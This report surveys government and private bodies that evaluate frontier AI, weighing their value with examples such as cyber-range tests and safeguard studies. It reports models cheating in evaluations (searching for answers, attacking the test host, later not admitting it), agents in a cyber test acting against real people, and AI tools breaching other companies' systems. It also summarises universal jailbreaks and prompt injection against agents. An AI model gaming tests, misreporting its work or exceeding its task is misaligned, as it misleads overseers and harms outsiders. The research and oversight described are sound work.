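# National and International Bodies for Evaluating Frontier AI Risk: Their Roles and Added Value

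## Frontier AI evaluation and the bodies that do it

Frontier AI evaluation is the structured testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and how well their safeguards hold. The companies that build the models do most of this testing. Since 2023 governments have done some of it too, through technical institutes, many of which began as "AI safety institutes". Private testing firms and non-profits, a few regulators and some international panels of scientists work alongside them. The government institutes test models, design new tests and tell ministers what they find, but with few exceptions they cannot order a company to do anything.

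The word "frontier" has no fixed meaning, because the models keep improving. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines it by capability alone and sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. The report also counts agents built on top of a model, which plan and carry out long tasks with little human help. The US government wants a more precise definition for its own purposes. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which new models count. Developers may ask whether a model still in progress qualifies.

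### What the tests look for, and when

Government testers concentrate on a few severe dangers. To test for cyber attack, they give the model some software or a mock network and see how far it gets in breaking in. Nobody can run the real experiment with biological and chemical weapons, so testers try to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows.

One example is a chemistry test from October 2026, which the company Scale AI built with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, officially CAISSI since the autumn of 2026). The government chose the subject. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) describes a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models, which got about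 half the questions right; the best got about 67%. More surprisingly, models that recognised a question as possibly dangerous mostly answered it anyway, and their willingness to answer did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit. The test measures knowledge and caution, but it is harder to measure whether a model would help a novice get further in a laboratory. The method for measuring this help, known as uplift, is still unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has draft guidance on it open for public comment until February 2027.

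The third danger is loss of control. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists the abilities to watch for: deceiving human operators, replicating without human help, and adapting to people's attempts to intervene. Qiao and colleagues think the conditions that could trigger such a catastrophe remain poorly understood, whereas misuse and crime have already caused harm.

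In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a cyber test, to mirror the tools a human attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that staff then paused the riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and could resume most of the work by 1 October. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own AI tools had breached other companies' systems, a few days before the August announcement of new US cyber tests.

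Frontier models need testing before release, not just monitoring afterwards, partly because nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 overview on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that developers struggle to predict how a model will respond to new inputs or where its upper limits lie. Release can also be hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though possibly not before someone has used it, but if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall downloaded copies.

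If evaluation results arrive in time, the developer can still add safeguards, limit who gets access, or wait. Where the damage could be wide and hard to reverse, Qiao and colleagues want tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. Setting the thresholds in advance matters as much as testing before deployment, because a company that picks its threshold after seeing the score, with a launch date already set, will probably find the score acceptable.

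Even testing a model before release may now come late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are emerging earlier, during development. A company's engineers may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it, and a test in the last week before launch cannot address the risks of that earlier use.

A good evaluation result does not certify that a model is safe. The British institute's founding paper states that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would bear no responsibility for release decisions. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since the testers may not have tried the right thing.

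### Four activities, one model

Evaluation, audit, assessment and regulation require different evidence and different powers, though people often use the terms interchangeably. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026, illustrates these differences.

Evaluating GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, means running it and recording what it does. CAISI has published an assessment of it on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. The AI Security Institute in London tested the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Neither body needed Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, because anyone can download its weights.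 Testers can evaluate a closed model before release only if the developer gives them access.

An audit would examine Z.ai's practices. It would establish which tests the company ran before 16 June, whether anyone there could have stopped the launch over a bad result, and whether internal records support what the company told the public. These questions can't be answered by downloading the model. An auditor needs documents, interviews and a company willing or obliged to provide them. The results of an audit can also differ from those of testing the model, because a careless developer may release a harmless model and a careful developer's tests may miss dangers.

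Scientific assessment reviews existing research and involves no new testing. For example, a panel of researchers would compare AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap with other published estimates, consider whether the gap is the same in biology as in hacking, and state how confident anyone should be in the findings. The governments at the first AI safety summit agreed on a report of this sort in 2023. It was to summarise existing research and identify gaps in it, without making policy recommendations.

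Regulators can block a model. The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It can request information from companies that provide models and impose sanctions, and it could use these powers if Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 in the EU. If AISI or CAISI found something alarming in the same model, its staff could publish the finding, warn ministers and contact the company, but they could not block the model themselves.

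In practice, bodies combine these roles. The AI Office is a regulator but also has a safety unit that evaluates models, and the founding paper of Britain's AISI gave it the job of housing the secretariat for the scientific report. The distinctions still matter because a government test of a model is easy to mistake for government approval, which does not exist in Britain or the United States.

### How the institutes came about

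In 2023 the British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, which it described as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. That November it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, whose mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. The institute's founding paper argued that the work belonged in government because developers' own tests followed no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and some national-security questions required secrets that only a state holds. The paper also ruled out a regulatory role for the institute.

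The United States announced its own institute at the same summit and placed it in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Japan followed early in 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study by the US think tank IAPS, groups these three together. All three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Safety evaluations were central to their work, which consisted of research, standards and cooperation.

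At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in a network. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not been part of the Seoul agreement, while Germany and Italy had joined the agreement but were not members of the network.

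The word "safety" began to disappear from these bodies' names in February 2025, when the British one became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed at least the institute's stated remit, since the 2023 founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to evaluate.

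In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre was to support American innovation and check commercial systems against security standards.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the new name to the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology, but does not explain why "safety" was dropped. Two of the leading members had already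 dropped the word, so the Network may have thought no explanation was needed.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Within two weeks, AISI was referring to its American partner, CAISI, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Much of CAISI's published work, including its assessment of GLM-5.2, still carries the older initials.

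The centre's testing has changed less than the language around its renaming suggests. Its current task list still covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reports that the centre announced new agreements in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which include testing before release. The centre's wider mission, however, has become more openly national. Staff are to assess "adversary" systems for back doors and foreign influence, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help to secure US dominance in international standards. Loss of control is not among the centre's named examples of risk, although NIST has since published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

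### Who does what in December 2026

The Network's membership has not changed. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), written after a July meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten members. Australia, one of the ten, announced a dedicated institute only in November 2025, a year after the Network's first meeting.

| Body | Founded | Main work | Standing |
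|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | 2023, as AI Safety Institute | Tests frontier models, researches safeguards, coordinates the Network | Part of the science ministry; no power to compel |
| US: CAISI, officially CAISSI | 2023, as US AI Safety Institute | Unclassified tests, assessments of foreign models, guidelines | Part of NIST; voluntary agreements |
| US: NSA, with CISA and the Treasury | Frontier role dates from 2026 | Secret benchmark to decide which models are "frontier" | Voluntary for developers |
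| EU: AI Office | 2024 | Enforces the AI Act; its safety unit evaluates models | Regulator; Network member |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Evaluation guidance and standard procedures | No regulatory powers; Network member |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Testing methods and research, based at a university | Network member |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Evaluation and research, based at a state laboratory | Network member |
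| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Runs and funds safety research | Network member; also abbreviates to CAISI |
| France: INESIA | 2025 | Coordinates existing state bodies on evaluation and security | Network member |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | Research through universities and other partners | Outside the Network |
| China: China AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | Links Chinese institutions and represents them abroad | Outside the Network |
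| Private evaluators, such as Scale AI and the non-profit METR | Various | Build tests and run them on other companies' models | No public authority |
| International AI Safety Report | 2023, as the "State of the Science" report | Summarises research on capabilities and risks | Advisory |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | Assesses evidence for UN members | Advisory |

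China has no single counterpart to AISI. The association brings together several institutions, and others work under their own names. One of these institutions, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, calls itself Beijing-AISI and helped write the World Internet Conference report.

A body's inclusion in the table does not prove that it can test a frontier model. The British AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its US counterpart, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and had no permanent director in November 2026, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Many countries have fewer resources than either. Qiao and colleagues reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying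 what companies do. They caution that the review is not a ranking of countries. The pattern is still plausible, because a country can found an institute much faster than it can staff one.

Most of these bodies also have no power to require or forbid anything. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal means of making a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. AISI's position in October 2026 was that it did not seek to impose requirements on developers. The United States also continues to rely on voluntary arrangements, including for hacking tests. The White House settled the details of those tests in August, days after two leading developers admitted that their tools had broken into other companies' systems. The EU's AI Office is the clear exception among the bodies in the table.

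## What a public evaluator adds

Britain's AISI has tested more than 30 frontier models, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, the science department that runs the institute. This figure shows how active AISI is, but not whether it found anything that the developers had missed.

A public evaluator's added value is what people know, decide or prevent only because it exists, minus its costs. Tests, papers and staff show how active a body is. It has to be active to add value, but even a very active body may add none.

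The number of flaws an evaluator finds doesn't measure how much it adds, because others might have found some of them too. Suppose an institute finds 40 flaws in a new model's safeguards, and the developer fixes them all before release. If the developer's own staff would have found 30 of them by launch day, the institute kept ten flaws out of the released model. If hobbyists would have reported six of those ten within a week of launch, the institute gave the public a week of protection from those six. A week matters a great deal if the flaw helps someone make a weapon, and otherwise perhaps very little.

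DSIT has budgeted £240 million to cover AISI's costs over the four years from April 2026, about £60 million a year. The institute also hires scarce experts who could be doing useful work elsewhere, and it takes up developers' time shortly before a launch. The testing itself sometimes does harm, as when agents in AISI's cyber test targeted real people. AISI runs such tests with some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*.

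The comparison also needs a realistic alternative. If AISI closed, some of its £60 million a year could pay for private testers, so comparing the institute with no outside testing at all overstates what it adds.

### The argument for a public body

The case for a public evaluator rests on four premises:

1. Decisions about frontier AI need evidence on how dangerous the models are.
2. Developers have reasons to produce too little of that evidence, or to present it favourably.
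3. Private evaluators cannot fill the whole gap.
4. A public body can obtain the skill, secrets and access that the work requires.

The argument needs all four. Distrust of developers, for instance, only supports having some outside tester, and a non-profit would do.

### Who would use the evidence

AISI and CAISI cannot stop a release, so a sceptic can fairly ask which decision their evidence is supposed to change. A company may hear their findings and still launch on schedule.

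Evaluations can inform decisions other than whether to launch a model. Banks and hospitals have to decide how fast to patch their systems, ministers whether to legislate, and security services what to watch for. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament from March, that AISI shares its findings with government departments to help them manage risks to critical national infrastructure. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), mentions several exercises and briefings that helped officials plan for new AI abilities. The findings are also meant for the public. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the aim of publishing two years of AISI's results was to "cut through hype and misinformation".

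This answers the sceptic in principle, but neither Narayan nor Beaumont names a plan or purchase that changed because of a test, so the briefings still count only as activity. Narayan was also asked how AISI receives systematic information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure, and described close collaboration with developers but named no channel for reporting such incidents. AISI seems to share evidence more reliably than it receives it.

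### Developers as judges of their own models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, gives two reasons why a developer's own testing falls short. First, its staff cannot foresee everything that outsiders will do with a model, and people in a close-knit team tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Second, the company wants to launch, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. The paper compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where the authorities had deferred too much to the manufacturer's own certification.

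However, developers know their models best. They have access to the training data and the model's internal workings, and they have far more computing power and months to use it. Brundage and colleagues concede that outside assessors put in only a fraction of the effort that the best internal teams do. Companies also have selfish reasons to look hard for risks, since a disaster would drive customers away.

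A public evaluator can add value even if the developer understands the model better, since it only needs to find one thing that the developer missed or would have kept quiet. Similarly, shareholders want an audit even though a company's finance director knows the books better than any auditor, because the person who knows most will not always report most fairly. A developer is also badly placed to know some things, such as how its safeguards compare with a rival's under the same attack. An assessor who works with several companies can make that comparison and pass a good fix from one to another.

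The developers' advantage is a strong argument against one kind of public testing, in which an institute reruns a company's own test with less time and poorer access. Unless the institute brings a new question or skill, it is unlikely to find anything new.

### How far private evaluators reach

Private evaluators can be as sceptical of developers as civil servants can, and some have already done difficult work with confidential material. METR, a US non-profit, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. To add value, a public evaluator has to offer more than this kind of review.

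One reason to have a public evaluator is that too few organisations test the safety of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated that, in December 2025, only a few hundred people did this work full-time, including the staff of government institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, had 15 to 20. AISI had more technical staff than those two organisations had employees combined.

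These small teams also rarely had more than a few weeks with a model, and often had only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Most could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. They relied on the developers' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic used outside testers regularly, while Meta, Mistral and xAI did so less consistently. No outsider is known to have tested a Chinese model before its release.

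Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. An auditor at the lowest level relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while an auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company. The best existing work reached the lowest level, and they think the top two are not yet feasible for anyone. They want the lowest level to be the minimum for all frontier developers and the second level for the leading ones.

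The paper concludes that private bodies should do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum standards for auditors, accredit them and punish negligence. It argues that most governments cannot match private salaries or adapt quickly to new kinds of model. It also cites the risk of concentrating power in governments, which will already be writing and enforcing the rules. Several of its authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the answer. The argument may still be right, and it fits the United States well, where CAISI has little money. It fits Britain badly, since AISI managed to hire more specialists than the best-known non-profits.

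A shortage of private testers is a weak reason for a permanent public body, because more funding can fix it. A government could pay METR to triple in size. The government would then need officials who could tell a good test from a bad one, and Brundage and colleagues warn that overseers without their own technical expertise risk becoming "rubber stamps". This is a reason to have a competent public team, though possibly a smaller one than AISI.

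A more durable reason is that some tests have no paying customer. Z.ai did not hire AISI to measure how well GLM-5.2 could hack, and it is hard to see which company would have paid for that test. A charity might have, since charities already fund much of the private testing, but they choose their own causes and can stop funding at any time.

### Skill, secrets and access

The last premise holds for only some public bodies. AISI has the skill. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a UK government press release, calls AISI's testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world. AISI also has agreements with the major developers, although it has no legal right to see a model. A country that founds an institute with a dozen staff and no agreements does not gain the ability to evaluate models, so the argument fails there.

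Even a skilled institute can do damage by reassuring people too much. Suppose AISI spends five days on a model, finds nothing alarming and says so. A hospital manager reads that the government has checked the model, and relaxes. But the test has not shown that the model is harmless, and the developer may change it a month later. If the hospital would have been more careful without the test, the institute's added value in this case is negative.

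Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap." The public believes an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. A government's name on an AI evaluation probably widens the gap.

AISI's policy of never declaring a model safe helps. Brundage and colleagues would go further by requiring every audit report to state what the auditors left out and how much confidence the work deserves, and by having its conclusions lapse automatically when the system changes materially. These rules are sensible for a public institute too, but they will not reach people who see only the headline, and the gap has persisted in finance through decades of reform. Careful wording can reduce this risk of public testing but not remove it.

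### What the state is supposed to bring

Supporters of public evaluators claim four particular advantages for the state, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Secret knowledge of threats is the advantage that a private body would find hardest to copy. Intelligence agencies know some of what hostile states and terrorists are attempting, and a tester with that knowledge can check whether a model gives the help such people actually need. Developers already withhold some details of how attackers might use AI to make weapons, because publishing them could help the attackers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists national security bodies among its partners. Outsiders have almost no way to judge how much secret knowledge adds. Beaumont's review gives no example of a flaw that AISI found only because of classified information, and if there is one, the institute may not be free to publish it.

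A public institute also does not sell services, so it can report an unwelcome result without losing a client and spend a year on a question that no client would ask. AISI still needs developers to keep sharing their models, so it still has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

A public evaluator also adds legitimacy. Members of Parliament can question a minister about AISI and get an answer on the record, as they did in March, and the accounts of its parent department go before the House of Commons. No legislature oversees METR's priorities. Other governments may also find it easier to accept a finding from a state body than from a charity in California. However, legitimacy does not make a test more accurate, and accountability to ministers lets them redirect the work, as they did in 2025 when they removed the study of bias from AISI's remit.

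The advantage with the best evidence is that the state can pay for work that benefits everyone. If an evaluator publishes a better method, its rivals can copy it for free, so the evaluator has little commercial reason to develop it. Economists call such things public goods and expect markets to supply too few of them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. It also ran a study of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants, and published it in *Science*. AISI has also shown that the usual limits on an agent's computing power during a test change the ability being measured. This finding matters to everyone who runs such tests, but it would have been difficult to sell.

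AISI supports the Alignment Project, a consortium that distributes up to £27 million for research into how to keep AI systems to their intended goals, but a research council could award such grants without testing any models.

### Four outcomes

The definition of added value is easiest to apply to particular outcomes. In the dullest one, the institute repeats a developer's test and agrees with the result. The model launches on the same day with the same safeguards. Something has changed only if somebody had reason to doubt the developer and can now rely on the result, perhaps a minister or an insurer. If everyone already believed it, the test added a cost. (When a second test is worth paying for is a larger question.)

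Counting an evaluator's findings can understate its value. A developer that expects a government test in March may strengthen its safeguards in January, and the testers then find nothing. Brundage and colleagues think the prospect of outside review may have this effect. The effect is plausible but very hard to measure, because prevented flaws never appear in anyone's records.

In the second outcome, the institute finds a flaw and the developer fixes it. This is often the clearest success, but how much the institute added depends on whether someone else would have found the flaw in time, how much harm it could have done, and whether the fix worked. For example, a patch prevents very little harm if it blocks one wording of a dangerous request but ten others still get through.

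If instead the institute finds a danger and nobody acts, it has prevented nothing. It may still have added knowledge, but the value of that knowledge depends on who receives it. AISI's estimate of how far open Chinese models trail the best closed models in hacking did not change those models, but it gave people defending networks a rough idea of how long they had to prepare. A confidential warning that goes unread in a ministry adds nothing, and it may do harm if outsiders assume that somebody is dealing with the problem.

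The institute may also build a tool that others adopt. This can have a much larger effect than any single test, because the tool improves tests that the institute never runs. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and its companion tools, and DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point for evaluations. Estimating how much value this adds would require knowing what those users would have done otherwise. AISI contributed far more if they would have run no tests at all than if they would have written slightly worse software of their own. Widespread adoption also has a drawback, because a mistake in the shared tool affects the results of everyone who uses it.

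### What AISI's figures show

The permanent secretary, DSIT's most senior official, summarises AISI's year in the department's annual report. The summary mentions the 30 models, the technical staff, the access agreements, a published report on trends, and Inspect, but gives no count of vulnerabilities. Apart from the adoption of Inspect, it covers only AISI's activities and the means to carry them out.

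The counts of vulnerabilities come from ministers and from AISI itself, and the largest is the weakest evidence of what AISI adds because it measures activity. Beaumont reports that a test of AI agents with the company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. In June Narayan (2026), in a second answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament of "tens of thousands" from AISI's study of agents, in sectors including finance, healthcare and customer support. Neither said how many had been fixed. Gray Swan specialises in testing safeguards, so it might have run a similar exercise with another sponsor. The figure shows that agents were easy to attack and that AISI helped to attack them on a large scale.

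Beaumont gives a much smaller but more informative number, writing that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". Some were new universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. The flaws were in the defences of leading models, in an area where failure could be catastrophic, and AISI was working with the people who could fix them.

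Narayan's March answer comes closest to showing a counterfactual effect. In it, Narayan credits AISI's testing with finding "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, addressed before release. Brundage and colleagues also cite safety problems that AISI and CAISI found in testing and developers fixed before launch. It is reasonable to believe that at least some of these flaws would otherwise have reached users, since the developers had strong reasons to find them first and had not.

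The number is unknown. Narayan did not give one, and neither answer compares AISI's findings with what the developers' own staff or private testers had found or were about to find. This information would be easy to collect. For each flaw, AISI could ask the developer whether its staff already knew of it and whether they had finished testing that safeguard. A few months after release, AISI could check whether the fix had held. It could then publish the totals without describing any attacks.

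## Testing models: how it works and what it has found

The weight AISI's findings deserve depends on how its staff reached them, and a test AISI published on 1 December 2026 shows most of the steps. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI has built.

### One test from start to finish

Testers first decide what they want to find out and which models to test. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it focuses on models likely to match or beat the best available. The question behind Zero Energy came from an earlier result. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that staff then built a series of harder networks,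 known as cyber ranges, to find out whether a model could also get into a better protected one.

Testers also have to agree with the developer on their access to the model. OpenAI's models were tested on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off. This was appropriate because the safeguards would have hidden some of what the models could do, but it means that the result does not describe the version the public uses.

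The next step is to build the network. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The builders planted a chain of weaknesses, so testers can count how many steps a model completes before it gets stuck. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model that gets in has found a way that the builders left open unintentionally.

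A language model by itself only produces text. Testers therefore connect it to software that runs its commands on a virtual machine and returns the output, so it can use each result to choose its next command. They also limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, in each run. On The Last Ones, the limit is 100 million. If the limit is too low, the model appears less capable than it is.

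A model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so testers repeat the task. GPT-6.2 Astra got into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

The network might have been easy, so AISI also ran an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison. It failed every time. Other tests use people as the baseline. AISI grades its shorter cyber tasks by the experience a human would need, from a technically minded novice to an expert with more than ten years in the field. For biological and chemical misuse, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, planned to compare people using a model with people using existing tools such as internet search.

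Staff then read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did, to check whether the model solved the problem or found a way around it, and whether the test itself worked. Tests can go wrong for mundane reasons. For example, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start on Zero Energy.

The results go to the developer, which may be able to fix something, and to the parts of government that have to prepare. For its first two years, until December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results primarily within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now publishes more, and for Zero Energy it released a summary and a full paper. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The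 simulated network had no security team to notice the intruder.

### Two years of rising scores

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) was the AI Security Institute's first public account of its results as a whole. It drew on tests of models released between 2022 and October 2025. By the end of that period, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly one time in ten in early 2024. Measured in the hours a human expert would need, the length of the cyber tasks that models could finish alone was doubling about every eight months.

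By spring 2026, the doubling had sped up beyond that estimate, and the newest models had risen above the AI Security Institute's earlier trend lines, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

The trends report gave more encouraging results on safeguards. AISI's specialists found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, but the expert time needed to break the protections against biological misuse rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Developers can evidently make attacks much harder when they try. In February 2026, however, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an attacker may not need those hours of expert work.

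### Open and closed models

AISI estimates that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trail closed ones by four to seven months. To calculate the lag, staff compared each open model's release date with those of closed models that had scored about the same.

The tests used two kinds of task. The first was a set of 70 short problems in skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Each model had five attempts at each problem, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second was a handful of cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, which each model attempted ten times.

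| Open model | Closest match on the short tasks | Result on The Last Ones | Cost of one full-length range run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under seven months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older | $1.19 |

The headline lag fits GLM-5.2 well, but it understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro was on the range, where it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. The AI Security Institute treats the range results as weaker evidence, partly because it has few ranges. Also, a model that gets stuck on a range may have been unable to perform a particular hack, or it may have lost its way in a long task. The short tasks have a weakness too, since only eight of the 70 are at expert level.

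Cost may matter as much as the lag. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models. V4-Pro was worse at hacking but more than 70 times cheaper, so someone attacking thousands of poorly defended targets might prefer it.

Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who got round V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove much of the training that makes it refuse. One possible answer is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on open protein models and reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective, but that further training could undo it.

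AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also could not establish whether open developers would reproduce the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. In a later joint British and American test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a considerable gap between it and the leading models.

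### An American test of safeguards

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and covered security and political content as well as ability. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their tasks.

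The second finding matters more for most users. A determined criminal can strip the safeguards from any open model, so the 94% mainly reflects how little effort this takes. But a company that lets a DeepSeek agent read its email is exposed to anyone who can send it a message. AISI's study of open models would not have detected this danger, because its tasks measured how well a model could attack, not how easily others could turn it against its owner.

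### Models that cheat

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which had tried to cheat in AISI's cyber tests. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. The study defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that lies outside the task or that the rules forbid. Without being prompted to cheat, some models searched the internet for the answer, while others attacked the machine they were running on or probed the testing software in case it would leak the solution.

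Staff could not read every transcript closely, so another language model checked them for cheating. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. That is about 67 and 37 runs respectively. These are minimum figures, because the monitoring model may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI suspects that how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's ability.

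When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also a poor guide. It often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

Cheating can make a model look more dangerous than it is by turning a failure into an apparent success. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them, though reviewers could miss a model that cheated well enough. AISI adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that evaluators under pressure to keep up with releases may not have time for these checks.

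### What a result can and cannot establish

If the transcript is clean, a success shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts leave no reasonable doubt that it can break into a network like Zero Energy, although by the usual statistical standard its true success rate could be as low as about 78%.

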